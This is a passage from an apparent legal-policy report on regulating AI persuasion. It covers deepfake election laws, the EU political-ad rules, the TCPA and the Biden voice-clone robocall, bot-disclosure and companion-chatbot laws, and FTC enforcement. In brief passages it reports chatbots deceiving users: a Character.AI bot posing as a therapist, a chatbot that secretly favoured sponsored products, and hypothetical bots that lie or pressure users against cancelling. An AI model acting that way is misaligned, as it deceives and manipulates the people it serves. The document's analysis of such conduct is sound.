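Kohls lost because he was not at risk under the law, which covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. He had labelled his video as parody. He argued that the law might deter others from sharing his work, but people had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times and he had no evidence that anyone had been deterred.

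Franson had a better claim, since she had shared the same video after Elon Musk reposted it without the label. But she had waited sixteen months to sue, and she had voted for the law. The judges thought someone who needed urgent help would have asked for it sooner. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but the court said its role was not to give guidance.

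Labels also have a practical weakness because a repost can remove them. Kohls's video lost its disclaimer in one repost, and under Minnesota's wording that changed the same clip from clearly lawful to arguably criminal.

In July 2025 a judge paused X's constitutional claims against Minnesota's deepfake law pending the Kohls appeal, but let its Section 230 claim go ahead (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That claim failed on December 2, 2025. Judge Laura Provinzino found no evidence that X ever distributes deepfakes with intent to affect an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X had said that it is indifferent to its users' motives. FindLaw notes that the wider case continues.

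The intent requirement gave Minnesota's law some protection against challenges from platforms. A platform that merely hosts videos is hard to convict under the law, so it also has trouble showing that the law threatens it. AB 2655 lacked this protection because it required platforms to act.

Courts may still strike down Minnesota's law, because it applies only to speech about elections and requires no proof that anyone was deceived, and because the Eighth Circuit struck down an older Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures in 2014. In Minnesota's favour, intent to "influence the result" covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, which weakens the viewpoint objection that helped to defeat AB 2839. The law also lets satirists avoid liability by adding a label they design themselves.

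### Montana

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on deepfakes instead of banning them. It applies to AI-made content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" or to deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened inquiries. The committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. The commissioner then said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters held that this did not end the case. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarises her order of September 16,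 which uses the same reasoning as Mendez's. She found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and that, although the state's interest was compelling, the law was not narrow enough.

The flyers are a hard case for any rule because they probably gave some voters a false idea of what the candidates had worn or written, but may also have been crude commentary on the candidates' politics. If SB 25 covers only AI-made images, a designer who pasted in the same flags by hand could have sent the same flyer without a disclaimer.

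Watters blocked the law only for Bartel and the committee, citing *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court limited orders that protect people who are not part of a case. Her order let them run the ads they had planned for the general election, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Mendez's order on AB 2839 likewise covers only the named plaintiffs. Anyone else who makes a satirical deepfake in either state would have a strong defence but no guarantee that it would succeed, so a small campaign without a lawyer may give up on a lawful ad.

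The Babylon Bee, a satirical site that sued California, has also challenged a New Mexico law that requires disclosures on AI-made satire, according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

### Did the laws fail because they named AI?

The legal problems with these election-advertising laws mostly did not come from singling out a technology. AB 2839's main definition doesn't depend on AI. It covers media that someone "intentionally digitally created or modified", which includes ordinary photo editing. Minnesota's definition likewise depends on how realistic the result is. Neither Mendez nor Watters seems to have objected to a state's choosing one technology over another. Deleting every reference to digital tools from AB 2839 would have left its distinctions between topics, viewpoints and speakers in place, and the law would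 have covered even more speech.

Laws that mention no technology have failed on similar grounds. Mendez cited a 2023 Fourth Circuit decision against a North Carolina law on "derogatory reports" about candidates. In 2016, the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. Those laws and the one in the Eighth Circuit's 2014 case covered lies told by any means, while California's rule on workplace meetings did not concern lies.

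The better explanation is that these laws restricted political speech without requiring fraud or concrete harm. The FEC's ban is much narrower because it applies only when someone misrepresents on whose behalf they are acting. A ban on lying about the date of an election would also be easier to defend. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law could probably mention AI and still be upheld, though it would be odd to forbid a false polling date in a cloned voice and allow it on a leaflet.

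Naming a technology could still make a law slightly harder to defend. A state that restricts only AI fakes has to explain why they are worse than other lies. The persuasion experiments don't show this, because they tested text and conversation rather than fake footage of candidates. The evidence from the courts is also limited. One judge decided both California cases, Montana's order is preliminary, and no court has compared two laws that differ only in whether they name AI.

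Election-advertising law faces a trade-off that did not arise in lending. Courts are most likely to reject the broad wording that would be hardest to evade. The narrow fraud rule should survive, but it does not cover a fake clip in an independent group's ad.

That trade-off is less severe for a sportsbook or an insurer. US courts give commercial advertising weaker protection, under a test from *Central Hudson* (1980). A state may ban misleading commercial messages, and it may restrict truthful ones about lawful products if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. A ban on offers that exploit signs of problem gambling would still face a challenge, but the state would not have to prove it chose the least restrictive rule possible.

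### The EU's political-advertising regulation

The European Union took a broader approach, which US courts would be unlikely to accept. Most of Regulation 2024/900 began to apply on October 10, 2025. It covers paid messages, messages from parties' in-house campaigns, and other campaign material, published "by any means", if they come from a political actor or are designed and likely to influence a vote or legislation. Sponsors can't avoid the rules by leaving out certain words, waiting for a certain date or moving online. The regulation does not cover opinions expressed in a personal capacity.

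The EU's regulation on political advertising requires each ad to carry a label and a notice that identify the sponsor, the amount paid and the election it concerns, but it doesn't forbid false or manipulative content. Online, a campaign may target people with personal data only if they provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling by political opinion, ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics, even with consent. It deals with AI mainly by requiring disclosure when AI helps to choose the audience. The regulation is closer to the sportsbook problem than any of the American deepfake laws, because it restricts the choice of recipient as well as the message.

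Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules applied. It complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad and that reliable data on local elections was lacking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in July 2025. It called the requirements unworkable and withdrew ads on social issues as well as elections.

The companies had their own reasons to call the rules impossible, but stopping political ads was probably also the cheapest choice. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be nearly $10 billion on its 2024 sales. Political ads in Europe can only have been a small part of those sales, so a company unsure about the definition would rather stop running them than argue over it.

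The main early problem with this broad rule was therefore that it removed a large amount of lawful advertising that lawmakers had wanted to make transparent, not that advertisers evaded it. A well-known politician can still reach voters through unpaid posts, but a new party or a small charity loses a cheap way to find an audience. Some persuasion will presumably move to influencers and ordinary-looking accounts, where an undisclosed payment breaks the rules but is harder to detect. A party's own chatbot could count as political advertising under the in-house wording, even though no platform sells it. With Google and Meta out of the market, the consent rule applies to far fewer targeted ads, and it will be hard to find out whether it would have protected anyone.

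## What happened when laws named the calling machine or the bot?

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the closest precedent for a law that names a persuading machine. It restricts calls made to mobile phones without consent if the caller uses an "automatic telephone dialing system", usually called an autodialler, or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". For home landlines, the restriction covers only calls that use such a voice.

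The voice rule has lasted much better than the autodialler definition, although both come from the same statute and the same courts have considered them. The autodialler definition describes how a machine works, while the voice rule describes what the person who answers hears.

### Dialling from a list

In 1991, telemarketers used machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence. These machines rang hospitals and emergency lines, and could tie up every line of a business whose numbers were consecutive. Congress based its definition of an autodialler on these machines. The US Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (2011) defines an autodialler as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and then dial them.

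Callers later switched from dialling random numbers to calling stored lists of customers and likely buyers. Many probably did so without thinking about the law, because calling past customers produces more sales than calling random numbers. They probably gained from the change, whereas a sportsbook that replaces its model with a fixed rule loses some profit.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, tried to keep the definition useful by deciding in 2003 that autodiallers included "predictive diallers", which work through a list and connect whoever answers to a sales agent. Courts disagreed about such readings for years, until the Supreme Court settled the question in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021).

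Noah Duguid received texts warning of log-ins to a Facebook account that he said he didn't have. Facebook had sent them to numbers already in its database (Romoser, 2021, *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law*). The case depended on whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to "produce" or also to "store" in the law's definition of an autodialler. If it applied only to "produce", any device that stored numbers and dialled them automatically could be an autodialler. The Court chose the narrower reading, which applied the phrase to both verbs and excluded Facebook's system. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in the opinion that Duguid's reading would cover virtually all modern mobile phones, according to Courthouse News.

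The narrow reading also makes it hard for a consumer to prove that a caller used an autodialer. The law firm Manatt describes a later case in which a borrower testified that a lender's staff had told him they were using an "auto dialer". He lost because the lender flatly denied using a random or sequential number generator and he had no evidence to contradict the denial.

Florida adopted a broader definition three months after *Duguid*. Its 2021 law covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, which included software that worked from a list. The broad definition came with generous damages, and a wave of class actions followed. This led the legislature to narrow the law in 2023. It changed "or" to "and" and required people who received unwanted texts to ask the sender to stop, then wait 15 days before suing.

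### An artificial voice

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes current AI technologies that generate human voices, so the law did not have to be amended to cover voice cloning. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that the restrictions apply even if a live agent is on the line controlling the voice. AI robocalls remain legal with the right consent, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out, although headlines called the ruling a ban. Telemarketing calls generally require prior written consent.

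In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts must interpret the TCPA for themselves in civil enforcement cases and need not accept the FCC's reading, according to NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power*. They can still treat the agency's view with respect. The ruling soon led to disagreement, and Troutman Pepper (2025) reports that two district courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day.

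The FCC's ruling on AI voices should survive better than most, since a synthetic voice is "artificial" in ordinary English. Many cases won't depend on that reading, because a message generated in advance and played to everyone is prerecorded whether or not the voice is artificial. The ruling matters most when a model speaks and responds live.

The voice rule has limited reach over text messages. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a text counts as a call, but that a text containing a video isn't a call "using" a recorded voice if the recipient has to press play (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026)). In 2022 a district court in California rejected a plaintiff's argument that a chatbot's conversational texts gave the impression of a human "voice". The court thought the argument wasn't frivolous but found that the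 statute didn't cover silent messages (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Court Finds Text Messages From a Chatbot Do Not Constitute* (2022)).

A language model that texts customers from a stored list could therefore avoid both triggers, even if it is more persuasive than any recording. The TCPA's separate do-not-call rules, which don't depend on what machine is used, might still apply to sales texts. But courts disagree about whether a text is a "call" under those rules too, according to TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026).

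AI may also make violations harder to prove. In June 2026 a Kansas court let a voice claim proceed because the plaintiff had received substantially identical voicemails, some cut off mid-sentence, which suggested they were prerecorded (TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026)). If a model worded every message differently, plaintiffs could not use identical wording as evidence.

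### $500 a call

People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, and a court can triple that if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully. They don't have to show that they lost money or believed anything the caller said. WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer lawsuits, counted 14 TCPA suits in 2007 and 4,860 in 2016.

Public enforcement has been much weaker. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 but had collected $6,790. Private lawsuits were therefore the more credible threat to any company with assets in the United States.

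But a fixed sum per call can bear little relation to the harm. A jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls with a recorded voice, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial court to reconsider whether an award that large was constitutional. The rule also gave some people a reason to seek out calls. Melody Stoops of Pennsylvania bought at least 35 mobile phones so that she could sue over calls to them, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that she had no standing to do so. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clarifies District Courts' Independence from FCC's TCPA Interpretations* calls the TCPA one of the most dangerous class-action devices in history. Law firms that defend companies have an interest in that view, but Stoops's case shows that the complaint has some basis.

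The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much illegal calling the law stops, because lawyers sue companies that can pay, and overseas scammers can rarely be made to. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, another measure, fell from over 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in 2024. Over the same period, the call-blocking company YouMail estimated that total robocalls rose slightly, from 50.5 billion to 52.8 billion a year.

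Those totals include lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders, so illegal calls could still have fallen. People may also have stopped bothering to complain. Phone companies were introducing caller-ID checks and better blocking in these years, so it is hard to tell what effect the TCPA had. Complaints at least did not surge after *Duguid* narrowed the autodialler definition.

### One robocall, several laws

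On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters with a message in a clone of President Biden's voice. The message called Republican efforts to influence the primary "a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November.

FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) traces how the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged it:

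1. He wrote the script and had a street magician make the recording with voice-cloning software, for $150.
2. He gave a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, a list of likely Democratic voters.
3. He told it to display the number of a local Democrat who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.
4. Voice Broadcasting sent the calls through the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. The carrier Lingo Telecom put a number of them onto the telephone network.

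Kramer dialled from a list, so the calls would probably have fallen outside the autodialler definition. Several other laws applied.

| Proceeding | What the accuser had to prove | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Caller-ID fraud: FCC against Kramer | He knowingly caused a misleading number to appear, with intent to defraud or cause harm | $6 million fine in September 2024, which Kramer refuses to pay |
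| Carrier duties: FCC against Lingo | Lingo failed to meet the rules for verifying caller IDs | $1 million settlement in August 2024 |
| State criminal charges: voter suppression | He knowingly tried to deter people from voting by deception | Acquittal on all 11 counts in June 2025 |
| State criminal charges: impersonation | He falsely presented himself as a candidate | Acquittal on all 11 counts in June 2025 |
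| Civil suit against Kramer | He tried to intimidate or coerce voters, sent a recorded message without consent, left out who was behind it and misrepresented its origin | Default judgment in November 2025 for $22,500, with a nationwide injunction; Kramer refuses to pay |
| Civil suit against the three companies | They shared responsibility for the same violations | Agreed dismissal for Lingo in March 2025 and a consent judgment for the other two in May |

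None of these laws required proof that Kramer had used AI. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse him of breaking the TCPA. The agency's ruling on AI voices came 18 days after the calls, and the caller-ID charge avoided any argument about whether the ruling applied to earlier calls. The cloned voice still mattered as evidence that Kramer intended to deceive, and as a reason for a larger fine. The FCC set a base fine of $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was so serious, and applied it to the 3,000 calls it had checked.

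The criminal case was the most direct test of a rule about the harm itself, and the prosecutors lost. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but told the jury that they were a warning about the dangers of AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll (CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). They also said Kramer hadn't impersonated a candidate, since Biden had not put his name on the ballot and the message never stated Biden's name. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so it isn't known which argument persuaded them.

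The civil suit succeeded partly because it required less proof. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal didn't prevent the suit, because a civil plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The three voters who sued had all recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, so they would have recovered nothing under a law that required a lost vote. The court awarded each of them $7,500, which was $500 under the TCPA plus $2,000 under New Hampshire's election laws, with the total tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. But Kramer never appeared in court, so nobody argued his side and the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' factual claims.

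Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters or the FCC (Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025)). The FCC can't force him to pay its fine. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the agency's fines become binding only if the Justice Department sues within five years and wins a jury trial. The department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer.

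The carrier, Lingo, was an easier target for the FCC than the consultant, just as payment companies were easier targets than sweepstakes casinos. Lingo had wrongly given the calls the highest caller-ID rating, according to JD Supra's *FCC Proposes $8 Million in Fines*. Within 16 days of the calls, the FCC told all other US carriers that they could block Lingo's traffic unless Lingo dealt with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. A telephone company can't survive being blocked by other carriers, so this threat was harder to ignore than a letter to a consultant. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

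### Bots that have to identify themselves

California passed the first US law on undisclosed bots in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. To violate the law, the user must also aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

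Suppose a shoe shop's chatbot calls itself Emma and claims to be human. The shop has hidden that Emma is a bot, but it probably hasn't deceived anyone about the content of the conversation unless Emma also says something false about the boots, such as that she has worn them for years. The law would also not cover a chatbot that pretended to be human to win a charitable donation or a petition signature, because neither is a purchase or a vote in an election. Experiments have found that AI can increase both donations and petition signatures.

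The definition of a bot leaves another gap. It covers an online account only if all or substantially all of its posts are not the result of a person. An operator who has someone approve each post could argue that the account is not a bot. An earlier draft was broader, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that it would threaten anonymous speech by people wrongly accused of being bots.

California's attorney general does not appear to have publicly enforced this law. Many companies may comply because disclosure is easy. But the offence requires proof of the operator's intent, victims often can't tell that there was a bot, and the law has no equivalent of the TCPA's damages of $500 a call, which give individuals a reason to look for violations.

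Most newer laws drop the requirement to prove intent to deceive. Several cover companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner over many conversations.

| Law | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses must say that a customer is talking to generative AI if the customer clearly asks; some professionals must say so unprompted in high-risk conversations | State consumer-protection agency |
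| Maine, 2025 | Businesses must disclose a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Through the state's unfair-trade-practices law |
| New York, in force November 2025 | Companion services must remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, and must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
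| California, in force January 2026 | Similar duties, with a break reminder every three hours for known minors | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, passed in 2026, in force January 2027 | Disclosure, with a ban on manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged | Attorney general and individuals, under consumer law |

Maine's test is the easiest to apply to Emma. The shop would have to disclose that she is a bot even if everything she said about the boots was true. Utah's test would require the shop to disclose this only when a customer asked, which suits people who already suspect it.

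These laws protect people's interest in knowing what they are talking to, but in experiments, labels have done little to reduce persuasion. A reminder every three hours comes too late to affect a ten-minute sales conversation. California's companion law excludes bots used only for customer service, so a sportsbook's help-desk chatbot would probably be exempt even if it suggested another bet. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify, since some people use it for companionship and others use it to fix spreadsheets.

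The provisions closest to harmful persuasion concern conduct. A separate Utah law of 2025 forbids companies that run mental-health chatbots from using what a person tells the chatbot to choose or customise most advertisements. Someone who mentions their insomnia to such a chatbot shouldn't get an advert for sleeping pills as a result. California's lawmakers considered a comparable rule that would have barred companion bots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but removed it before passing the bill. Utah's 2024 law also says that a business can't defend itself against a consumer-law claim by blaming the AI for a statement. That clause names the technology only so that older duties still apply to it.

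New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, so it is too early to judge their enforcement. California's law lets users sue, which makes it more likely than the state's 2018 law to produce an enforcement record, but users must show an injury, which TCPA plaintiffs don't have to prove in the same way. The main cases so far have relied on older laws. Kentucky's attorney general, for example, sued the companion service Character.AI in January 2026 largely under the state's general consumer-protection act.

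## How far do general bans on deception and unfairness reach?

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI relies on a kind of law that covers almost every business in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever tool a company uses, and every state has a similar statute. If these laws work well against persuasive chatbots, legislatures have less need for AI-specific rules.

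The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC explained that Congress had chosen general words because any list of bad practices would soon become outdated or leave loopholes. However, section 5 does not cover a political campaign's chatbot, and the FTC has little or no authority over banks, most insurance and genuine charities.

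### What makes a practice deceptive or unfair?

The FTC (1983) told Congress that it looks for three things in a deception case:

1. A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. If the seller targets a group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is an ordinary member of that group.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

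The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone believed the claim or that the seller meant to deceive. It treats a material deception as likely to injure, so it doesn't have to prove injury separately. But sellers aren't liable for every silly misunderstanding. For example, a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America.

Unfairness has a different test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994:

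1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

This test does not require a lie. In a 1985 case before the D.C. Circuit, opponents of an FTC rule on consumer loans argued that the agency could act only against deceit, coercion or hidden information. The judges upheld the rule, which restricted contract terms such as those that let a lender take a borrower's wages without first going to court.

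State laws vary. North Carolina's courts ask whether conduct was, for example, "unethical" or "oppressive", without asking whether the victim could have avoided the harm. Sawchak (2014) complains that this makes cases unpredictable, though it presumably also lets courts reach some manipulation that section 5 would miss. New York recently expanded its attorney general's powers to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones (Morrison Foerster, *MoFo's State + Local Government Enforcement Newsletter (Winter 2026)*, 2026). Under the new law, a company can be abusive by taking unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect their own interests, which describes a well-timed betting offer better than anything in section 5 does.

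### Three automated persuaders

The table applies the federal tests to a chatbot that lies about a product, a truthful offer that reaches someone in distress, and a companion chatbot that builds attachment to keep a user paying.

| What the FTC must prove | Lying chatbot | Truthful offer | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception:** a misleading claim or omission | Easy with a transcript | Hard, since nothing is false | Possible if it poses as a person or a therapist |
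| **Deception:** materiality | Usually presumed | Irrelevant without a misleading claim | Plausible, if the user pays because of the claim |
| **Unfairness:** substantial injury | Money spent on the product | Money lost, perhaps a little each from many people | Fees or a health risk, but rarely distress alone |
| **Unfairness:** not reasonably avoidable | Easy if buyers can't check the claim | Hard for adults who could ignore the offer | Hard for adults, easier for children |
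| **Unfairness:** no greater benefit | Easy | Disputed | Disputed, since many users value the company |

#### The chatbot that lies

Suppose Emma, the shoe shop's chatbot, says that a pair of leaky boots is waterproof. The claim is false and material, and the shop can't avoid liability by blaming the model, because the FTC doesn't need to prove intent.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a real chatbot that told a comparable lie. While consumer groups were testing it, the Character.AI bot posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The FTC's position is that fine print may not cure a misleading message, so a notice on the page calling the characters fictional might not protect the company. The agency also thinks a seller can break the law by deceiving someone at first contact,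 even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. That would help against a bot that opens by posing as a human.

Hiding a motive can also count as deception. The FTC (2016) has a policy against advertisements disguised as independent content. The chatbot in the e-book experiment, which secretly favoured sponsored titles, would probably fall under this policy even if everything it said about the books was true.

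#### The truthful offer

A sportsbook that sends a truthful offer to a customer after an evening of losses hasn't deceived anyone in the usual sense. The offer omits the reason for its timing, but the FTC doesn't treat every omission of helpful information as deceptive, so a case against the sportsbook would have to rest on unfairness.

Like causation, injury is easier to prove for a whole group than for one person. In the earlier made-up example, the offer produced 15 extra bettors for every 100 losing customers who received it, so 100,000 offers would produce 15,000 extra bettors. If each loses $40 after counting the bonus, their losses total $600,000, or $6 per offer. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

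The main difficulty is avoidability, because the sportsbook would argue that the customer could have ignored the message. The FTC could reply that the company chose the moment when ignoring it was hardest. The 1980 statement partly supports this reply, since it treats it as unfair for sellers to take advantage of an obstacle to free choice, such as by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. But the case behind that example was mainly about lies, and the agency limited its use of "undue influence" to "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury".

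Its other examples involve much cruder pressure. One company took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought something. Sales teams at a dance studio wouldn't let customers leave the room without signing a contract. A court might find a text message mild by comparison.

More recent cases about interface design don't fill this gap. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led players to buy things by accident. Those players never agreed to the charges, whereas the gambler chose to bet.

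#### The companion

Suppose a companion app costs $10 a month, and when a user mentions leaving, the chatbot says it will miss them. An adult who knows the chatbot is software may not be deceived, and the FTC generally ignores exaggerations that people don't take seriously. A deception case is stronger if the company aims the app at children, because the test is then what an ordinary child would believe.

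The user's dependence may be the most serious harm, but under the 1980 statement emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. A health or safety risk can, and the FTC once acted against a company that gave away razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. Evidence that a chatbot encourages self-harm would therefore count for much more than evidence that users are miserable without it.

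Causation is also easier for the agency to prove than for a bereaved family. The agency has to show that a design is likely to cause injury across many users, while the family has to show that it contributed to one death, which may have had several causes.

The company would argue that adults can cancel and that many users enjoy the conversations. Both points have some force, but users' attachment makes cancelling difficult. The legal scholar Luke Herrine proposes reinterpreting the injury, avoidability and balancing tests around domination. If courts accepted that reading, it might be easier to take into account the power that attachment gives the company over a customer.

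### The FTC's cases since 2024

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies as part of "Operation AI Comply". According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of the cases as involving old kinds of schemes, such as deceptive business opportunities. The table includes two cases from that sweep and three others.

| Company | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" couldn't match a human lawyer, as it had claimed | $193,000 |
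| Rytr | Its writing tool could produce fake customer reviews | 2024 order against the review tool, withdrawn in December 2025 |
| Cleo AI | It misled people about cash advances and made cancelling hard | More than $15.8 million in refunds |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | They falsely claimed to sell an "Active Listening" AI marketing service | $930,000 in total |
| Amazon | It enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and obstructed cancellation | $2.5 billion |

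The Cleo figure comes from *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026), and FTC (2026) gives the total for the "Active Listening" firms.

These cases mostly concern companies that lied about AI or about an ordinary service, not AI that manipulated customers. They show that section 5 works against familiar lies in new businesses, but provide little evidence about the truthful offer or the companion.

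#### The order that the FTC withdrew

Rytr sold a tool that wrote text for its subscribers, including reviews with details the subscriber had never supplied. In 2024 the FTC argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive others. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two, and Andrew Ferguson was one of the dissenters.

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the FTC had only two members, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They voted 2–0 to set aside the 2024 order against Rytr. In its new order, the FTC concluded that Rytr had not violated section 5 and that the 2024 order unduly burdened AI innovation.

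The legal reasons for setting aside the order are better than the politics might suggest. Fox Rothschild (2026) explains that Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. The 2024 complaint showed that subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, but not that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the agency to want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness again. Section 5 is therefore strongest against a company that deceives its own customers and weaker against one that supplies a tool others could use to deceive.

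Still, the Commission's membership had changed over the year without any change in the facts about Rytr. Enforcers can change the reach of a broad law without a vote in Congress, as the CFPB's settlement with MoneyLion also showed. The FTC did say it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law.

#### Amazon and the narrower statute

The Amazon case shows what the FTC can do with a more precise law. In a 2023 complaint, the agency accused Amazon of steering shoppers into Prime subscriptions they hadn't knowingly chosen, then making them click through several pages to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

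The case rested on both section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which covers online subscriptions. The Act requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The judge ruled before trial that Amazon had broken the Act by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms, and did not have to decide whether the design was manipulative in general.

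The 2010 Act names a channel and a type of contract, but Amazon couldn't have escaped it by changing its software. It would have had to give up recurring online payments, which Prime depends on. The Act would also apply to a companion app with a monthly fee. A chatbot that pleads with the user for ten minutes before letting them cancel would arguably break the duty to keep cancellation simple, and that breach is easier to prove than an unfair emotional attachment.

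### Money, staff and politics

The narrower statute made the Amazon penalty possible. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 itself. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't get refunds under the provision it had relied on for decades. The FTC can still seek refunds after a separate administrative case, but it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is hard when every statement in a betting offer is true.

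In the earlier model of evasion, a company that faces no fine risks only the profit it would lose by stopping. Unless it is certain to be caught, it can expect to make more money by continuing until the FTC orders it to stop. State penalties and private lawsuits can change that calculation.

The FTC also has a small staff to enforce a law that covers most of the economy. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100, and those employees also handle mergers and competition cases. Precise rules could make the agency's work easier, but writing them is slow and risky. A federal appeals court threw out its "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

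Unfairness is the part of section 5 that best fits manipulation without lies, but it has also caused the FTC the most political trouble. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The *Washington Post* warned of a "national nanny", and Congress reduced the agency's powers. According to an FTC account of the period, the agency then almost stopped using unfairness, which became "the theory of last resort" in the 1990s.

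### Companion chatbots and Character.AI's bankruptcy

States and families have brought the main cases against companion-chatbot companies. Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses Character.AI of unfair and deceptive practices for marketing a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. It also names the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Florida's attorney general has gone further, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants a court to keep ChatGPT from minors and stop the company from developing models without outside safeguards.

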